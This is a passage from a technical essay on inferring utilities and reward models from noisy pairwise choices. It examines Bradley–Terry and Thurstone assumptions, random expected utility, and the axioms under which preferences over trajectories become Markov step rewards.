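This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that it contains τ. Choices reveal only the ratio d/τ, so a program that fits the ordinary formula recovers s/τ, not s. The unit of the score is therefore the size of the person's errors. If she became twice as erratic while wanting the same things, her scores would be half as far apart, and training with a divergence penalty would produce a different policy.

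The same formula can also describe choices made by a group of labellers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each labeller has a fixed bias about each answer, so the only randomness is in which labeller judges the pair. If the biases are independent and Gumbel-distributed, the choice frequencies again follow the logistic curve, but they now measure disagreement between people. Normally distributed biases give Thurstone's model.

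Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that the errors need not be Gumbel to produce logistic choice probabilities between two options. Such a choice depends only on the difference between two errors, and other error distributions have exactly the same logistic difference. For choices among three options, the Gumbel distribution is the only one that satisfies Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker assumption, that choice probabilities stay the same if every option on offer gets the same number of duplicates.

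A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can ignore the exact distribution of the individual errors. But she has to assume that the difference between two errors is logistic, and no theorem proves that this holds for her labellers.

### One set of choices and three curves

Suppose the cautious owner, whose standard gamble put Slow at 0.95, picks Fast over Slow in 73.1% of comparisons and Slow over Crash in 98.2%. The log-odds are 1 and 4, so with Crash set to 0, the Bradley–Terry scores are 4 for Slow and 5 for Fast. The shortcut through the loading bay, with its 10% chance of Crash, has an average score of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. This is higher than Slow's 4, so a program that maximises the average score sends the robot through the loading bay. The owner would object, because on this scale her vNM utility for Slow is 4.75, which is higher than the shortcut's 4.5.

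Thurstone's normal curve also fits the same two frequencies exactly. It turns them into utility differences of 0.62 and 2.10, which put Slow 0.77 of the way from Crash to Fast, compared with 0.80 for the logistic curve. The two curves usually give similar fits, as Hamilton and colleagues say, but the difference here can change a decision. For example, a riskier route that crashes 21% of the time and otherwise gives Fast has an expected utility 0.79 of the way from Crash to Fast. A program using the logistic curve would therefore choose Slow, while one using the normal curve would choose the riskier route.

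Curves with heavier tails change the answer far more. If the difference between the errors follows a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the same frequencies put Slow at 0.95.

| Curve | Slow, with Crash at 0 and Fast at 1 | Slow or route with 10% crashes? | Slow or route with 21% crashes? | Predicted rate of Fast over Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.80 | Route | Slow | 99.3% |
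| Normal | 0.77 | Route | Route | 99.7% |
| Cauchy | 0.95 | Slow | Slow | 98.3% |

The Cauchy curve agrees with the owner's standard gamble here only because of the numbers in the example. Someone with just the two frequencies would have no reason to choose that curve.

More comparisons can help the analyst choose between the curves, since each implies a different rate of picking Crash over Fast. But telling the logistic curve from the normal one would mean distinguishing a 0.7% rate from a 0.3% rate, which takes several thousand comparisons of that pair. A larger set of options closer together in utility would require fewer comparisons, because each would be less one-sided.

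### Easy comparisons and near-certain ones

Even with the right curve, choice frequencies do not give a reliable utility scale if labellers' errors are larger for some pairs than for others. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, and labellers pick the correct one 99% of the time, the difference in score is 4.6. If one of two long medical answers contains a dangerous error that is hard to spot, and labellers pick the safe answer only 65% of the time, the difference is 0.6. The spelling mistake then counts as more than seven times as bad as the medical error only because it is easier to see.

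When choice frequencies are near 100%, a single choice can also change which route looks better. Suppose the owner compares Slow with Crash 100 times and Slow wins 97. The logistic fit then puts Slow at 0.78 (keeping the fitted difference between Fast and Slow at 1), and the route with 21% crashes looks worth taking. With 98 wins, Slow rises to 0.80 and the route looks too dangerous.

Some of those clicks may be slips. If the owner never actually prefers Crash but presses the wrong button 1.8% of the time, the distance of 4 between Slow and Crash reflects only how often she misclicks. A crash that injured somebody would also lose to Slow 98.2% of the time, so it would appear no further from Slow than a crash that only wrecked a parcel. Unfortunately, this makes the data uninformative in the region of the scale where rare disasters lie.

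### What would make the scores vNM utilities

There is a condition under which the inference works. Write EU(L) for the average vNM utility of a lottery L. Suppose that for every pair of lotteries

P(L over M) = F((EU(L) − EU(M))/τ),

with the same known curve F and the same τ throughout. In other words, the owner adds an error to expected utility, and the spread of her errors doesn't depend on what she is comparing. A certain outcome is a lottery with one possible result, so ordinary comparisons fall under the same rule, and for them the formula becomes F((u(x) − u(y))/τ). Fitting F to enough comparisons of certain outcomes then recovers u/τ, up to a constant. That is a positive affine transformation of u, so a program may maximise its average.

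The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not imply this condition, because they describe which lottery the owner prefers but not how often she will choose the other one by mistake. A good fit to her choices between sure outcomes doesn't establish it either, since those choices could follow a strength-of-preference scale v while her choices between gambles follow u.

The cautious owner fails the condition if F is logistic. Her vNM utility makes the step from Crash to Slow 19 times as large as the step from Slow to Fast. With constant errors, log-odds of 1 for Fast over Slow would require log-odds of 19 for Slow over Crash, and she would pick Crash about once in 180 million comparisons, but she picks it 18 times in a thousand. The two frequencies are consistent with several explanations. She may make larger errors when more is at stake, her errors may have heavy tails, or her choices between certain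 outcomes may follow a different scale.

Asking the owner the same question about a gamble perhaps fifty times would reveal the failure. If scores of 5, 4 and 0 were her vNM utilities and the logistic noise were constant, she would choose the shortcut over Slow σ(0.5) of the time, or 62%. If she usually chooses Slow, that assumption is false.

### When the utility function itself varies

In *Random Expected Utility* (2006), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained inconsistent choices differently. In their account, the owner maximises expected utility without error at each moment, but her utility function changes from one moment to the next.

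They proved that choice probabilities arise in this way if and only if they satisfy four conditions. Adding an option never makes the owner more likely to choose one that was already there. Her choice probabilities change continuously as the proportions in a mixture change. Ties aside, she never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on offer. Mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, which is the independence axiom restated for probabilities.

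The two accounts differ on that last condition. Suppose that, whether the owner chooses Fast or Slow, a coin toss first decides whether the robot crashes anyway. The difference in expected utility halves. With constant errors and logistic noise, the rate at which she chooses Fast drops from 73.1% to 62.2%. If her utility function varies instead, the rate stays at 73.1%.

On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, if every one of the owner's utility functions ranks Fast above Slow, she picks Fast every time, however small the advantage. A rate of 73.1% would mean that she really prefers Slow 26.9% of the time, and it would not show how far apart the two are in utility. Frequencies in standard gambles, by contrast, show how her utility for Slow is distributed. With utility fixed at 1 for Fast and 0 for Crash, if she refuses the shortcut with 10% crashes nine times out of ten, her utility for Slow exceeds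 0.9 nine-tenths of the time. Varying the crash rate traces out the whole distribution.

### Risk aversion and additive noise

Additive errors cause another problem when economists use them to measure risk aversion. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester pointed out in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that, with common families of utility functions, the predicted probability of choosing the safe option can be lower for a more risk-averse person.

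Suppose a person chooses between $100 for certain and an even chance of $300 or nothing. Utility is (1 − exp(−rx))/r, where x is in hundreds of dollars and a larger r means more risk aversion, and the errors are Gumbel with τ = 0.1. Under this model, a person with r = 1 takes the safe $100 in 83% of choices, and one with r = 2 in 86%. At r = 5 the rate falls to 73%, and at r = 10 to 62%. The rate falls towards 50% because a large r shrinks the differences in utility while the errors stay the same size. An analyst who observes a rate of 73% therefore cannot tell whether r is 5 or about 0.72. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend letting r vary at random, a special case of random expected utility, because greater risk aversion then always means more safe choices.

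Nathaniel Wilcox had raised a related objection in *Stochastically More Risk Averse* (2011), but he kept the additive errors. To fix the problem, he divides the difference in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the pair, assuming that people judge differences relative to the range of outcomes they face. With this change, the predicted rate of safe choices in the example rises steadily with r.

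Wilcox designed this for gambles. When the owner chooses between two certain outcomes, the range of outcomes is the same as the difference she is judging, so the ratio is 1 for every pair. She should then pick the better outcome equally often whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Her frequencies of 73.1% and 98.2% don't fit this prediction. Still, the more people's errors scale with the range of outcomes, the less their choices between certain outcomes can reveal about distances.

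### Estimating vNM utility from noisy choices between lotteries

Chen and Liu accept additive errors with constant spread and build a full estimation procedure on them. The procedure applies to one person and to money prizes. The questioner shows the person K pairs of lotteries and records one choice from each pair. In a typical pair, one lottery offers a 40% chance of $47,700 and a 20% chance of $7,800, and the other offers a 70% chance of $26,900 and a 5% chance of $95,000. Both pay nothing otherwise.

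The analyst lists the N different prizes that appear anywhere in the questions, y_1 to y_N. For pair k, let q_kj be the probability of prize y_j in the first lottery minus its probability in the second. The difference in expected utility is then Σ_j q_kj u(y_j), which is linear in the unknown utilities. With z_k = 1 if she picks the first lottery and −1 if she picks the second, the log-likelihood is

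−Σ_k log(1 + exp(−z_k Σ_j q_kj u(y_j)/τ)).

Chen and Liu restrict the shape of u before maximising this. Utility must rise with money, each extra dollar must add no more utility than the one before, and the slope must stay below a limit L. They set u to 0 for no money and 1 for the largest prize. An analyst can drop the second restriction to avoid assuming risk aversion, and would have to drop it for outcomes like Slow and Crash, which are not amounts.

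The problem is awkward to solve as written because u and τ appear as a ratio. Chen and Liu replace them with a_j = u(y_j)/τ and g = 1/τ. The log-likelihood is concave in these variables and the shape restrictions stay linear, so the problem becomes a convex program, and standard software reliably finds the best solution. Dividing each a_j by g recovers the utilities. Connecting these utilities with straight lines completes the curve. No other admissible curve fits better, because the likelihood depends only on the utilities at the prizes.

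An estimate of g at either extreme is a warning sign. The program returns g = 0, meaning infinitely large errors, exactly when no admissible utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. If some admissible function agrees with every choice, g rises to the upper limit the analyst has set. In that case, as with the owner who picks Fast 100 times out of 100, the data do not determine how small the errors are.

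A unique solution requires N − 1 independent questions. Repeating a question or asking a combination of earlier ones does not add to this count. The questions can all compare sure outcomes. With Fast, Slow and Crash, for example, it is enough to ask about Fast against Slow and Slow against Crash. The procedure would then return a "vNM utility" of 0.8 for Slow, although the owner had never considered a gamble. Applying that utility to her choices between gambles relies on the assumption that noise is constant, which only questions about gambles can check.

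#### How accurate the estimates are

Chen and Liu prove that with well-chosen questions, the error in u/τ at the prizes shrinks in proportion to √(N/K). Between prizes, a further error is proportional to the widest gap. Finer detail therefore requires disproportionately more questions. They suggest working in rounds, each with a fresh set of varied questions about the existing prizes and one question that introduces a new prize. After R rounds, the number of prizes is roughly proportional to R, and the number of questions to R².

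The rate is useful for planning, but the bound itself is not, because it contains the factor 2 + 2·exp(2c), where c is the upper limit on 1/τ. Chen and Liu set c to 100 in their simulations, which makes the factor about 10⁸⁷.

Those simulations use an artificial person with a smooth, risk-averse utility function for sums up to $100,000. With 50 prizes and up to 5,000 questions, errors fell steadily when the program estimated τ but hardly changed when the analyst fixed τ at a wrong value. Requiring utility to be increasing and concave made the estimates converge faster. In another test, with 200 prizes and 1,000 questions, the overall error was 1.62 for sets of questions that met the independence requirement and 2.57 for sets that didn't.

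However, the artificial person chooses almost at random. Her utilities lie between 0 and 1 but τ is 10, so she picks the better lottery at most 52.5% of the time and would repeat her answer to a question at most 50.1% of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that real people repeat their risky choices 75–85% of the time. With so much noise, 1,000 questions are too few. On the printed settings, an analyst who ignored the data and called every choice a coin toss would have had an overall error of about 1.2, less than the procedure's 1.62. Real respondents should be far easier to measure, although the simulations don't show how much easier. The simulations also generate every choice from the model that the procedure assumes, so they can't show what happens when errors vary from pair to pair.

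The difficulty that Apesteguia and Ballester found also remains for gambles near the top of the scale, even with utility fixed at 0 and 1 at the two ends. For the artificial person, $60,000 for certain beats an even chance of $40,000 or $100,000 by 0.019 in expected utility. Doubling her coefficient of risk aversion shrinks the margin to 0.003, so the more cautious person's choices look more random.

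Chen and Liu then choose investments by maximising the average of the estimated utility, and describe the result as robust to both response error and estimation error. Their proof for response error assumes that the error has the same distribution for every portfolio. Such an error adds the same constant to every portfolio's value at a given confidence level, so the best portfolio stays the best. The proof doesn't apply if the distribution varies between portfolios. Their result on estimation error covers only different curves through the same estimated points, not errors in the points themselves.

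They acknowledge that errors may depend on the lotteries and may not be Gumbel. They also expect normal errors to make the problem non-convex in general. This seems too pessimistic for choices between two lotteries, since the logarithm of the normal curve is concave and the same change of variables works. The example of the 21% route suggests it is worth fitting both curves to the same answers to see whether the decision changes.

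### One label per pair

All these methods need many choices from one person, but developers of language models usually have a single label for each pair. Sun and colleagues compare this with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from different language models. The Arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 contests per model. In typical training data for a reward model, by contrast, each answer appears in one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

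A single label cannot show whether the labeller would pick the chosen answer 55% or 99% of the time. If each answer's score were fitted separately, maximising the likelihood would push the two scores infinitely far apart. Reward models avoid this by computing scores from features of the prompt and answer. In the simplest version, which Springall proposed in 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are fitted by logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A neural network instead computes the score from an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. Similar answers get similar scores, so the network can pool labels from thousands of different pairs.

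When a network pools pairs, the choice frequency may reflect differences between the pairs rather than labellers' wavering over each one. Suppose the only difference a network can detect in a group of pairs is that one answer is longer, and labellers pick the longer one in 73.1% of them. The network learns a score difference of 1. Labellers might waver over each pair and pick the longer answer 73.1% of the time if asked repeatedly. Or they might never waver, because details the network can't detect make the longer answer plainly better in 73.1% of the pairs and plainly worse in the others. With one label per pair, both cases produce identical data.

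If the developer gave the network better features, and labellers always gave the same answer to the same pair, the differences in score would keep growing as the network learned to predict each verdict, although nobody's preferences had changed. The distances between scores therefore depend partly on which features the network receives. A cheap way to find out how much is to show some labellers the same pairs again after a delay.

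Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding and training gets close enough to the best fit. This supports pooling in principle, but the guaranteed rate is very slow for long embeddings. The bound shrinks roughly as n^(−m/(m + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and m depends on how smooth and regular the problem is. If m were 2 and d were 1,000, a million times more data would reduce this term by less than 3%. Real rewards may depend on only a few directions in the embedding, in which case learning could be much faster than in the worst case.

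Accurate probabilities also do not guarantee accurate score differences. A network that predicts 99.8% when the true rate is 98.2% is off by only 1.6 percentage points, but its score difference is 6.2 instead of 4.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so developers need not worry about the distances between scores. They propose training an off-the-shelf classifier instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 runs. Correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but not to maximise an average score. They also find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. If the noise is the same for all comparisons, comparing answers across prompts could supply some of the missing information about which improvements matter most.

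Another way to get more information from a label is to record how long the labeller took. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, and Kaufmann and colleagues use this in their ResponseRank method. They group comparisons that are likely to be alike in other respects, such as all those by one labeller, and sort each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. Training then favours scores that differ more between the two options when the answer was faster. The method uses only the order of the times, so a labeller who is slow on every comparison does not distort the scores. A comparison that is alone in its group contributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry term.

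Debreu extracted an ordering of utility differences from choice frequencies, and under reasonable assumptions such an ordering can determine a scale up to its zero and unit. In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% as much data. However, the simulated labellers answered faster when the difference in utility was larger, as the method requires. Real response times also depend on how hard the texts are to compare. A spelling mistake is quick to spot, so fast responses would exaggerate its importance, just as choice frequencies do.

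## From trajectories to a reward for each step

A language model's answer usually gets one score for the whole text. Developers of robots, game players and other systems that act over many steps usually give each step a reward instead, and judge a trajectory by its return, the sum of its rewards. Anyone who learns such rewards from comparisons therefore assumes that the owner's utility for a whole trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

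Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes the same assumption about goals in general. It holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can justify maximising an expected value, but not the assumption that the value is a sum.

### One number for each trajectory

If the owner's preferences over lotteries of trajectories satisfy the four axioms, every trajectory τ has a vNM utility u(τ), and she prefers the policy with the higher average utility. But the axioms don't relate the utilities of different trajectories to one another, so two trajectories that differ only in the last second could have very different utilities. If ten transitions (moves from one state to the next) are possible at every step, there are 10²⁰ trajectories of twenty steps, and each needs its own utility.

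It is always possible to turn these utilities into rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a transition t after a history h as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. When we add up these rewards along a trajectory, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty one. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, state the equivalence for runs of limited length: preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some reward that may depend on the entire history expresses them.

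The reward hypothesis is then true, but not in a very useful way. The reward for entering the loading bay could depend on everything the robot has done since morning, and the best policy might have to remember all of it. What developers want is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. (The problem hardly arises for a language model that writes a single answer. Its state is the text so far, which already contains the history, and training can pay the whole score at the end.)

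### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called memorylessness. Write τ·L for a lottery that begins with the trajectory τ and continues with the lottery L. For every τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

In other words, what has already happened makes no difference to which continuation is better. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four if and only if they have a vNM utility of the form

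u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), with m(t) > 0,

where the empty trajectory ε has utility 0. The proof uses the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Take a transition t that ends in s. The function u(L) is a vNM utility for the owner's preferences over lotteries that start from s. So is u(t·L), because memorylessness keeps those lotteries in the same order when t comes first. Two vNM utilities for the same preferences can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so u(t·L) equals r + m·u(L) for some number r and some positive m, both of which may depend on t.

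Each transition therefore needs two numbers, a reward r and a multiplier m for everything that follows. Suppose the robot carries fish to a market stall along two stretches of road, each with a sunny side and a shady side. Every stretch in the sun halves the value of the fish. If selling fresh fish has utility 1, the sale has r = 1, a shady stretch has r = 0 and m = 1, and a sunny stretch has r = 0 and m = ½. A run with no sunny stretch has utility 1, a run with one has utility ½, and a run with two has utility ¼. Memorylessness holds because, whatever happened on the first stretch, the owner wants shade on the second and would accept the same gambles about it. The robot can act well without remembering anything, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that this is true in general, provided that the utilities of endless runs converge.

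### Additivity and path-obliviousness

A plain sum of rewards requires every multiplier to be 1. The axiom that guarantees this is additivity. For trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, lotteries L and M that start from s, any lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that this is hard to interpret. It is stronger than memorylessness because N and K can differ, which makes them a sort of counterweight. If the owner prefers L to M strongly enough after τ₁ to accept K's replacement by a worse N, she must do so after τ₂ as well. So the past may affect neither the order of the continuations nor how much is at stake between them.

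The proof that additivity forces m = 1 is short. Let t be a transition that ends in s, and let τ be a trajectory from s whose utility is not 0. A fair coin between τ and ε is exactly as good as itself:

½τ + ½ε ∼ ½ε + ½τ.

Now put t in front of the first item on each side. Additivity allows this, because both items start from s and both get the same new beginning:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½τ.

Since ε has utility 0 and t on its own has utility r(t), the formula with the multiplier gives

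½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) = ½r(t) + ½u(τ).

The rewards cancel, leaving m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), so m(t) = 1. If every trajectory that can follow t has utility 0, the multiplier has no effect, so we can set it to 1.

The fish owner breaks this axiom. Let t be a sunny stretch and τ be the sale. A coin flip between "sunny stretch, then sale" and "nothing" has an average utility of ¼. A coin flip between "sunny stretch and no sale" and "sale straight away" has an average utility of ½, so she prefers it, although a sum of rewards would give both flips the same average utility.

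Additivity also implies that a better first part followed by a better second part makes a better whole. Suppose the robot can drop off a letter worth 0.1 at an office on the sunny side of the first stretch. Taken alone, the sunny stretch is better than the shady one, and a sale is better than no sale. But the sunny stretch followed by a sale is worth 0.1 + ½ = 0.6, while the shady stretch followed by a sale is worth 1.

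Path-obliviousness is stricter still, since it implies additivity and also that any two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good. If some state leads to all the others, the utility of a trajectory from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns each state a number called its potential. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as activities in which only the result matters, and gymnastics and diving as activities in which the manner matters too. A robot's owner could satisfy this axiom if she cares only where a parcel ends up. If she also minds the robot frightening her staff on the way, she could satisfy it only if the state records whom the robot has frightened.

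### Temporal indifference and the discount

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ for every step of delay. Bowling and colleagues derive the discount from preferences. They start with a way to express differences in utility as gambles. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D, so that u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)). Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α gives

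(1/(1+α))A + (α/(1+α))D ∼ (1/(1+α))B + (α/(1+α))C,

which is a statement about lotteries that the owner could confirm or reject.

Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, applies this to delay. It requires that t·A be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B:

(1/(1+γ(t)))(t·A) + (γ(t)/(1+γ(t)))B ∼ (1/(1+γ(t)))(t·B) + (γ(t)/(1+γ(t)))A

for all lotteries A and B and every transition t, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. When γ(t) is 1, the coin is fair. The owner then doesn't mind which of two possible runs has to wait while t happens, even if she much prefers one of the runs.

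The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have a vNM utility with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Substituting h for A and ε for B in the axiom, taking utilities, and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), where u(t) is the reward. The owner's preferences determine the rewards up to a choice of unit, and also the discount.

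A developer could find the discount with a standard gamble. Let t be a successful delivery with a positive reward r, so that two deliveries in a row are worth r + γr. The developer looks for the probability p at which the owner is indifferent between one certain delivery and a gamble that gives two deliveries with probability p and none otherwise. Then p(1 + γ)r = r, so p = 1/(1 + γ). An answer of 0.5 means no discounting, and 0.526 means a discount of 0.9. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for constructing rewards and discounts also compares each transition with its own repetition. A single answer is weak evidence of the discount, though. An owner who needs only one parcel a day might report p = 0.8 because the second delivery is of little use to her, and the formula would give a discount of 0.25. The axiom requires the same γ(t) whatever follows t, so it would be wise to repeat the question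 with a different second event.

A discount of 1 everywhere gives the plain total of the rewards, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 at certain steps splits a long run into separate episodes. For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every cutoff beyond some step, its runs are at least as good when both are cut off there. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

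Bowling and colleagues also prove that their axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ is fixed at 1. They claim that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but this seems to require γ(t) to be above 0. If γ(t) is 0, all continuations after t are equally good, which contradicts memorylessness unless the owner was indifferent between them anyway.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

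Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point. In his account the owner compares prospects, each of which is a state together with a policy to follow from there. He adds three axioms to the usual four. Policies that produce identical behaviour from a state are equally good there. The owner's plans for the next step agree with her preferences once she gets there. And changes to a policy matter less and less as they recede into the future. Together they imply

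U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · average of U(s′, Π),

where Π is the policy after action a and s′ is the next state. The factor Γ is positive and can vary with the state and action, and may even exceed 1.

Pitis illustrates the need for varying discounts with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can take a low, middle or high path and jump down one level at a time, but it can't climb back up. Walking forever on the low path has utility 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. He also assigns utilities to routes that start higher and jump down. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the utilities of the low path and these mixed routes determine every reward, including −3 for each step on the high path and −2 for each step on the middle one. Walking forever would then be worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle path, so the middle path would wrongly rank above the high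 one. Pitis proves that this happens for every fixed discount below 1, although the utilities violate none of his axioms.

Economists such as Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had argued that the multiplier can't exceed 1. If it did, putting the same step in front of a trajectory over and over would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that some repetitions are impossible. A chess player can't open by moving the same pawn to e4 again and again, so there is no reason she should have preferences about it. This argument seems right for chess, but weaker for a robot that could easily drive round the same loop all day.

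Pitis proves that for any fixed discount γ below 1, there is a reward that makes the owner's best policy optimal. This reward is R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · average of U*(s′), where U* is the utility of acting as well as possible from then on. But it can still put inferior policies in the wrong order, as it does in the cliff example. These mistakes matter most to a developer, because training seldom finds the best policy and labellers spend most of their time comparing imperfect behaviour.

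Combining aims that have different discounts can also violate memorylessness. Suppose the owner adds up two aims, one with a discount of 0.9 per step and the other with a discount of 0.5. Plan A gives 1 on the first aim, and Plan B gives 1.2 on the second. She prefers B now, but if both plans must wait one step, A is worth 0.9 and B only 0.6. The delay reverses her preference, which memorylessness doesn't allow. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general result in its title. Adding a clock to the state is enough in this example, because the reward can then weight the two aims differently at each step.

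### Two matching parcels

The clock is one example of a more general remedy. Suppose an owner is waiting for two parcels, each containing half of a machine. The robot attempts the first delivery, returns to the depot, and attempts the second. Her utility is 1 if both parcels arrive and 0 otherwise, because one parcel alone is worthless to her.

Suppose the owner can choose between two fair coin flips. The first gives her both parcels or neither, and the second gives her only the first parcel or only the second. If a and a′ are the rewards for delivering and failing to deliver the first parcel, and b and b′ are the same for the second, the average return is ½(a + b) + ½(a′ + b′) for the first flip and ½(a + b′) + ½(a′ + b) for the second. These are equal whatever the rewards are, so an owner with additive rewards must be indifferent. But this owner prefers the first flip, because its average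 utility is ½ and the second's is 0. Meyer used indifference to this kind of swap as an axiom in 1976, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that, together with memorylessness, it can replace additivity.

The conflict arises only because the state at the depot is the same whether or not the first parcel arrived. If the state records the first delivery, the developer can give a reward of 1 for delivering the second parcel after the first has arrived, and 0 for everything else. The return is then 1 for both parcels and 0 otherwise, as the owner wants. Additivity no longer requires her to be indifferent, because it exchanges only beginnings that end in the same state, and a successful first trip now ends in a different state from a failed one. If the state records both deliveries, her preferences are even path-oblivious, with a potential of 1 when both parcels have arrived and 0 otherwise. The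 policy also needs the record as input if the robot is to skip a pointless second trip.

#### Tasks that no step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found the same difficulty without using preferences over lotteries. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and prove that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state, as if the robot had to pass two gates in turn, keeping left at one and right at the other. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal, then left and right must each be optimal at both gates, so left-then-left is also optimal, even though it is unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues show that this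 task violates temporal γ-indifference, and cite later work by Abel and others that fixes the problem by constructing a richer state.

In another example from Abel and colleagues, one policy is acceptable and a second is not, although the two differ only in a state the system never reaches. This seems less worrying, because both policies produce the same behaviour.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, a program calculates how often each of them, and each policy that differs from one of them in a single action, is expected to visit each state. Linear programming then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and the others a lower one. They ran this test on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random tasks for each setting. In nearly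 every setting some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these proportions may not reflect how often a real owner would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward that is right in one warehouse yard may be wrong in another.

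Some researchers use a reward with several components instead of a single number. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), such a reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressiveness requires violating at least one of the axioms.

#### How much the state has to record

If the state records the entire history, the reward r(t; h) becomes a Markov reward, so any preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a Markov reward. A developer needs to know how little of the history the state can record for this to remain true, because twenty yes-or-no records multiply the number of states by about a million.

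Pitis describes a systematic way to build the state. He assigns two histories to the same state if they end in the same place and the owner ranks all future policies the same way after either of them. For the matching parcels, this separates histories in which the first parcel arrived from those in which it did not, because the owner wants the second parcel in one case and is indifferent to it in the other. But the method restores only memorylessness. The fish owner ranks the continuations identically after a sunny stretch and a shady one, so the method groups the two histories together and leaves the multiplier of ½ in place. To get a plain sum of rewards, the developer must also record the fish's condition.

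The extra record can also be a number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) belongs to a line of work that adds a running total to the state, which can accommodate goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. In an example from *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), consuming more now strengthens a person's habit, so the same consumption later may give her a different utility. A developer would have to record the strength of the habit, which is harder because nobody can observe it directly.

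Enlarging the state cannot repair a violation of independence. Bowling and colleagues consider a system that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, the average total is 1.5 and the variance is ¼. If it always chooses the opposite of the first number, the total is always 1, which is better when λ is above 2. To do this, the system must remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and recommend adding that number to the state.

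A step reward can then make the right policy optimal, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking. With λ = 4, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 reverses the order, because an even chance of 1 or 0 scores ½ − 4 × ¼ = −½, while a certain 0 still scores 0. This reversal violates independence, and adding a record to the state doesn't change the ranking of lotteries.

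### Questions for a labeller

Each of these axioms can become a question for the person whose preferences the reward is meant to represent.

| Axiom | Question | Does it need a lottery over trajectories? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The robot has reached this point in one of two ways. Does your choice between these two continuations depend on which? | Not to find a violation; yes for a full test |
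| Additivity | Would you rather toss a coin for both parcels or neither, or toss a coin for which one arrives? | Yes |
| Path-obliviousness | These two runs start in the same state and end in the same state. Is either better? | Not for this part; the additivity it implies does |
| Temporal indifference, with no discount | A coin will decide between two runs, and one of them must wait for a detour. Do you mind which one waits? | Yes |
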